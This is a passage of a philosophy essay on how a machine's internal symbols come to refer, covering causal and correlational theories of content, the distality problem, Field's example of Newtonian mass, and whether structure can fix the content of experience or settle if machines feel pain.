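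Strawson's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* explains it, is that a description singles out one thing only if it eventually relates that thing to something we perceive now. We can think of James I as the king who came to the throne in 1603 because we know how 1603 relates to the present. Such descriptions place things in a framework of space and time centred on the person using it, who must update it as they move around.

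The robot has a simple framework of this kind if it records each room's direction and distance from its current position. A duplicate robot in the distant region would store the same numbers, but each robot's numbers are measured from its own position. Each therefore has a map of its own flat, even though their internal states are identical. This answer works only if we give up the idea that internal states alone determine what they refer to.

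*Transcendental response* (2022), a teaching handout on Strawson's book, uses the composer Gustav Mahler to test how far pointing can fix what a name refers to. The description "The husband of Alma Mahler, who wrote the Sixth Symphony and died in 1911" might also fit someone in a duplicate region of the universe. But if a listener says "Mahler is the author of that music now playing", the name is tied to a sound in the room, which rules out the duplicate. In a second case, the listener identifies the music as Mahler's Sixth, but the orchestra garbles it so badly that the notes match a different composer's piece. The listener still seems to be talking about Mahler, so the handout suggests that pointing must be supplemented by a description. A causal theorist could agree that the listener means Mahler without appealing to a description, because the performance derives from Mahler's score and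 not from the other composer's.

A person or machine may be able to point to some things before being able to describe them. Raftopoulos and Müller (2002), in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, discuss experiments in which people follow several moving objects among others that look identical. A cue marks the targets at the start, and after that only their paths distinguish them. They propose that the visual system opens a "file" for each object and maintains it using location and movement, without first classifying the object. They also consider fixing the eyes on something a form of pointing.

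A robot could use such files to keep track of two identical chairs, but this would not fully settle what each file is about, because Quine's problem of rabbits and their parts returns. Tracking counts against the reading that a file is about a brief stage of a chair, since a stage does not last long enough to follow. But the seat of a chair follows the same path as the chair, so tracking does not settle which of the two the file is about.

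In 1985, Sloman claimed that causal links never fully remove ambiguity, as old arguments for scepticism show, and cited Strawson's book in support. The support is weak, because those arguments question whether the robot could *know* which of two identical flats it is in. Perhaps it could not, but it may still have causal links to only one of them, and its symbols can be about that one. Strawson himself used the duplicates to explain how we succeed in referring to one thing. Causal links fail to determine what a symbol refers to when they connect it to more than one duplicate, as with the two kitchens in the large flat.

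### Near and far causes

Even in a flat with only one tap, the robot's state has many causes. Light from the tap reaches the camera and forms an image on its sensor, the sensor's voltages change, and the robot stores T(g1). T might be about the tap, the light or the image. Philosophers call this uncertainty the *distality problem*. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson explains why the problem also affects theories based on function. If an animal's visual system has the function of responding to worms, it also has the function of responding to worm-shaped images on the retina, because it responds to worms by responding to those images.

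Neander proposed that a state is about the more distant of two causes when the nearer cause carries information about the more distant one but not the other way round. Peter Schulte objected with an imaginary insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Suppose toads need potassium and have evolved to snap at these insects only when the insects are red. Redness then carries information about potassium, so Neander's rule implies that the toad's visual state is about potassium, but she wanted such states to be about surface properties such as size and movement.

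Fred Dretske suggested in 1986 that having several ways to sense the same object could solve the problem. He accepted that a creature with only one, such as a bacterium that finds north with an internal magnet, has no clear capacity to misrepresent anything. But if the robot stores T when it either sees a tap or hears running water, then either the image or the sound can produce T. T is therefore not about just one of them, but plausibly about the tap, which causes both.

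Schulte's own solution is similar. He relies on *constancy mechanisms*, which track a stable property while the signals vary. As a tennis ball comes towards us, for example, its image on the retina grows, but the ball seems to stay the same size. Garson argues that Schulte's solution is a special case of Dretske's, since Dretske allows the routes to belong to different senses.

Neither version yet excludes the reading on which T means "a tap-shaped image or the sound of water". Schulte excludes it by requiring a state to be about its most natural cause, the one whose description needs the fewest uses of "or". Garson considers this requirement an arbitrary addition and prefers Dretske's appeal to learning. A kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound could also learn to recognise their smell, and the robot might likewise learn that damp air accompanies taps. No fixed list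 of signals can then give T's meaning, because the robot may later learn another. Garson concludes that the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signals it comes to use through learning.

This is a good reason to exclude the image and the sound, but only for machines that can learn new signals. Having several routes rules out causes between the robot and the point where the routes meet, but not causes further back. The plumber who installed the tap, for example, is also a cause of both the image and the sound. Schulte would choose the nearest remaining candidate, which is the tap. The robot's use of T supports the same choice, since the robot fills its tank at the tap.

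Probabilities alone are unlikely to settle what an internal state refers to. *Disjunction and distality* (Roche and Sober 2019) examines eight basic theories that define content by the probability of causes given internal states and of internal states given causes, along with 240 combinations of these theories. Some explain why a state means "x" and not "x or y", and some explain why it is about a distant object, but none does both. Something can also cause a state without being what the state is about and without the person making a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, someone asks what kind of animal is named Fido, and the question makes the listener think of dogs, although the listener has not mistaken the question for a dog.

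### Unfinished concepts

Sometimes we know which object a word concerns but not which of its properties. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field took an example from physics. Newton's theory treats the mass of an object as a single quantity, but Einstein's theory of relativity distinguishes two:

- *Rest mass* (or proper mass), m, is the same for every observer.
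- *Relativistic mass*, M, is the object's momentum divided by its velocity. It grows with the object's speed v according to M = m/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light.

An object with a rest mass of one kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms if it passes us at 60 percent of the speed of light. At ordinary speeds the difference is tiny. For a one-tonne car at 108 kilometres an hour, it is about five billionths of a gram. Newton had no measurement that could separate the two quantities, and each of them fits part of what he believed:

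| Statement | If "mass" means rest mass | If it means relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum equals mass times velocity | false | true |
| An object's mass does not depend on its speed | true | false |
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth | true | true |
| The Earth has more mass than the Sun | false | false |

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concluded that Newton's word *partially* referred to both quantities, without determinately referring to either. We can still call the third statement true and the fourth false, because those verdicts hold on both readings.

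Physicists later came to prefer using "mass" for rest mass. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, recounts that Einstein defined two relativistic masses in 1905, one for forces along an object's motion and one for forces across it. Einstein later avoided the idea and advised using only rest mass. But this later convention cannot settle what Newton meant by "mass", because physicists could have kept the word for relativistic mass and invented another for rest mass.

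Suppose a robot stores a number for each pair of rooms and uses it to predict both how far it must travel and how much battery power it will need. On bare floors, one number serves both purposes. Then the owners put a thick carpet in the hall, and the shortest route is no longer the one that uses the least power. Before that, nothing in the robot's use of the number determined whether it stood for distance or battery power.

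Sloman made a broader claim than Field, whose argument depends on two actual quantities that each fit Newton's use of "mass". Sloman held that any concept, ordinary or scientific, is incomplete if new theories about its subject could extend it. He also used the example of mass, but to show that a new concept may be impossible to define in older terms.

That possibility may not by itself make a word's reference indeterminate. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) agrees that nothing seems to decide which parts of a theory define its terms and which merely describe the things those terms refer to. But he argues that this imprecision normally leaves a term's reference definite. For example, we may have no answer to whether "taps control the flow of water" is part of the meaning of "tap" or just a fact about taps, but if the same objects fit the word either way, its reference is the same.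 The term "mass" is an exception because different parts of Newton's theory fit different quantities. Sloman was right that we can never rule out such a discovery, but it doesn't follow that every concept already has several referents.

### When indeterminacy does harm

Sloman saw openness as useful because it lets a concept develop, and he thought people mostly understand one another despite it. A post on the Alignment Forum, *syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, makes a similar point about communication between two agents. When one uses the concept "human being", the other needs to understand only roughly what it means. Neither needs a perfect definition, and the world need not contain a sharply defined category that matches the word. Rough understanding is enough to count the people in a room, but it doesn't settle whether an embryo is a human being, and people who normally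 agree may answer that question differently.

A critic can reply that belief and desire require definite content. The robot can be wrong about the kitchen only if some fact determines what it has stored about the kitchen, and it can get what it wants only if some fact determines what would satisfy it.

This objection has little force against Putnam's permuted readings. These readings never change a sentence's truth value, so on all of them the same beliefs are mistaken and the same outcomes satisfy the same desires. More ordinary ambiguities, however, can change whether a belief is mistaken. When someone hangs a poster of a tap in the bedroom and the robot stores T for that room, the robot has made a mistake if T is about taps but not if T is about tap-shaped images.

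Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, argue that error is possible even if a belief's content is whatever it positively correlates with. Suppose the robot stores T for 95 percent of the rooms that have a tap and for 5 percent of those that don't. T correlates with taps, but the robot is wrong whenever it stores T for a room without one. The paper also identifies conditions under which natural selection would lead an organism to form a belief that means "X" and not "X or Y". In the robot's case, though, T also correlates with tap-shaped images, so correlation alone doesn't determine whether storing T in response to the poster is a mistake.

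Desires raise the same difficulty. Suppose that, before the carpet arrived, the owners had trained the robot to prefer routes with low numbers. The robot now takes a longer route to save power. It has got what it wanted if the numbers stood for effort, but not if they stood for distance. Its earlier behaviour fits both interpretations. The owners can choose a meaning for future use, but their choice will not show what the robot wanted before.

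So indeterminacy is harmless as long as the remaining readings agree about every situation the machine meets. New situations can end that agreement even if the machine stays the same. Even when the readings disagree about one case, we can still identify errors in others. If the robot stores T for a room with no tap and nothing that looks or sounds like one, that is an error on all the readings discussed here.

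### The argument from experience

Conscious experience seems to be a case in which an internal state has one definite content. We can decode a string of bits as a picture or as music, depending on the program we use. But someone who sees a red square is not equally having an experience of a green triangle, whatever an outsider makes of the state of their brain. Lässig develops this contrast into an argument that, with its assumptions spelled out, runs roughly as follows:

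1. An experience of a red square is not equally an experience of a green triangle.
2. Two brains in exactly the same physical state have the same experience, whatever their surroundings.
3. What an experience is like depends on what the brain represents.
4. So the state of a brain must itself determine what it represents, at least well enough to exclude a green triangle.

This conclusion conflicts with the proofs by Newman and Putnam if the structure of the brain's states is all that counts, because the proofs show that another reading is always possible. Either the structure of a brain determines more than the proofs allow, or experience depends on something besides structure.

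Lässig suggests that a rich pattern of relations could determine the content. In the digit experiments, a neuron's own similarities to the others were not enough, and a trained decoder did much better when it also had the similarities among the other neurons. But the experiments also relied on labels and other background information. Lässig hopes that a "universal decoder", trained on many kinds of network, could infer this information from structure too. Researchers would presumably have to train this decoder on networks whose contents they already knew. The decoder could then show that certain structures reliably go with certain contents, but not why they do.

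Lässig also proposes a test on living brains, comparing how ambiguously the visual cortex represents what people consciously see and what it processes unconsciously. The argument allows for unclear experiences. Things at the edge of vision look vague, but the brain could still have the definite content that something indistinct is there.

Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, makes a stronger claim about structure. Its algorithm takes a description of a system in a particular state and produces a mathematical structure that, according to the theory, specifies what the system is experiencing. The theory leaves open which parts of the structure correspond to, for example, redness or squareness, which Chalmers has called its "Rosetta Stone problem".

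Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, argues that the difficulty may be worse than a missing translation. When researchers say that an experience has a certain structure, they usually mean that the items in the structure are features of the experience, such as shades of colour, and that some relation with the right pattern exists among them. On this definition, Newman's theorem implies that the algorithm's output determines only how many features an experience has.

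We can explain to people which relation we mean by asking them how similar two colours look. Kleiner argues that we cannot do this with animals that lack a suitable language, or with language models, which do not use language as we do. A theory of such systems has to describe their experiences by structure alone, so Newman's problem is most serious in these cases.

Each of the replies that Kleiner discusses adds something to bare structure:

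- Lyre appeals to relations in space and time, which he thinks the senses carry over from the world into the brain.
- Chalmers requires the relations to be natural ones, much as Lewis did for reference.
- William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup conclude that experiences have intrinsic qualities, which are not a matter of relations at all.
- Kleiner would change the definition, so that a claim about structure requires more than the mere existence of a relation with the right pattern.

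Kleiner's reply is the most economical, because it makes integrated information theory's claim a substantial one that could be false. But it does not explain how we would discover which relation in a machine's experience the theory describes. Even if we knew the right relation, a symmetry in the structure would leave open which of the matching items is which.

We can also avoid the conflict by rejecting one of the argument's steps. Lässig presents the conclusion as conditional on the assumption that experience depends only on what is inside the brain. Someone who rejects step 2 can say that surroundings and history help determine what a brain represents, just as they help determine what a name refers to. They must then accept that two physically identical brains could have different experiences.

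Someone who rejects step 3 can separate what an experience is *like* from what it is *about*. Seeing a red square could feel one definite way even if nothing settled whether the experience was about the square, the light or the image on the retina. This position requires giving up less, and it fits the earlier examples. Newton presumably had definite experiences when he weighed things, but they did not make his word "mass" refer to one quantity.

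Step 1 is harder to reject, but Lyre shows how we might reinterpret it. He treats particular experiences as strictly relational, so that seeing red consists in how the experience relates to others. If the pattern of relations had an exact symmetry, there would then be no further fact about which of two matching experiences was the red one. This may never happen, because human colour experience seems too irregular to have such a symmetry. In any case, step 1 only requires experience to exclude a green triangle, so smaller uncertainties can remain, such as the exact shade of red.

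### Whether a machine really feels

Sloman ended his 1985 paper with a question he thought would remain even after we had described exactly how a machine resembles and differs from a person, namely whether the machine really feels pain. Someone attending to their own pain might ask, "Does the machine really have *this* experience?"

Sloman compared this to pointing at a spot in the air and asking whether one's finger will really be in *this* location in five minutes. A finger that stays still will be in the same place relative to the table, but the Earth will have carried it about 9,000 kilometres relative to the Sun. Sloman held that a location has no identity apart from its relations to other things, though people before Einstein might have thought there was a further fact about whether it was *really* the same location. He held that the same is true of experiences. He concluded that the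 question about machines is ultimately an ethical one, which calls for a practical decision about how to treat them, "if they leave us any choice".

Critics can object that Sloman treats a question of fact as a matter of decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* notes that even after we have explained a mind's structure, functions and behaviour over time, we can still meaningfully ask why it is conscious. If that question has an answer, we can't settle it by decision. A surgeon may decide to treat a motionless patient as unconscious, but if the patient is awake and in pain, the decision is a mistake. The analogy with location doesn't remove this worry, because a location is definite once we know what to measure it from, whereas a person's pain seems to be real without any point of comparison. Sloman would reply that this appearance is misleading,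 but the analogy only illustrates that claim and doesn't prove it.

The dispute continues. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) treats the question as one science can answer, and argues that consciousness requires continual learning, which language models lack. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) argues that science can study the brain activity that accompanies experience but cannot settle questions about experience itself, because science requires a third-person perspective. It compares a science of consciousness to a science of the meaning of life.

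If the 2026 essay is right, we would have to decide how to treat machines without knowing whether they feel anything. That supports the practical half of Sloman's conclusion, but not his claim that there is no further fact to discover. If there is such a fact but we cannot find it out, we could harm a machine that feels pain without ever learning that we had done so, which is a reason for caution. If Sloman is right, no hidden fact could make our decision wrong in that way, and we would have to defend it by the similarities we can find and our reasons for caring about them.
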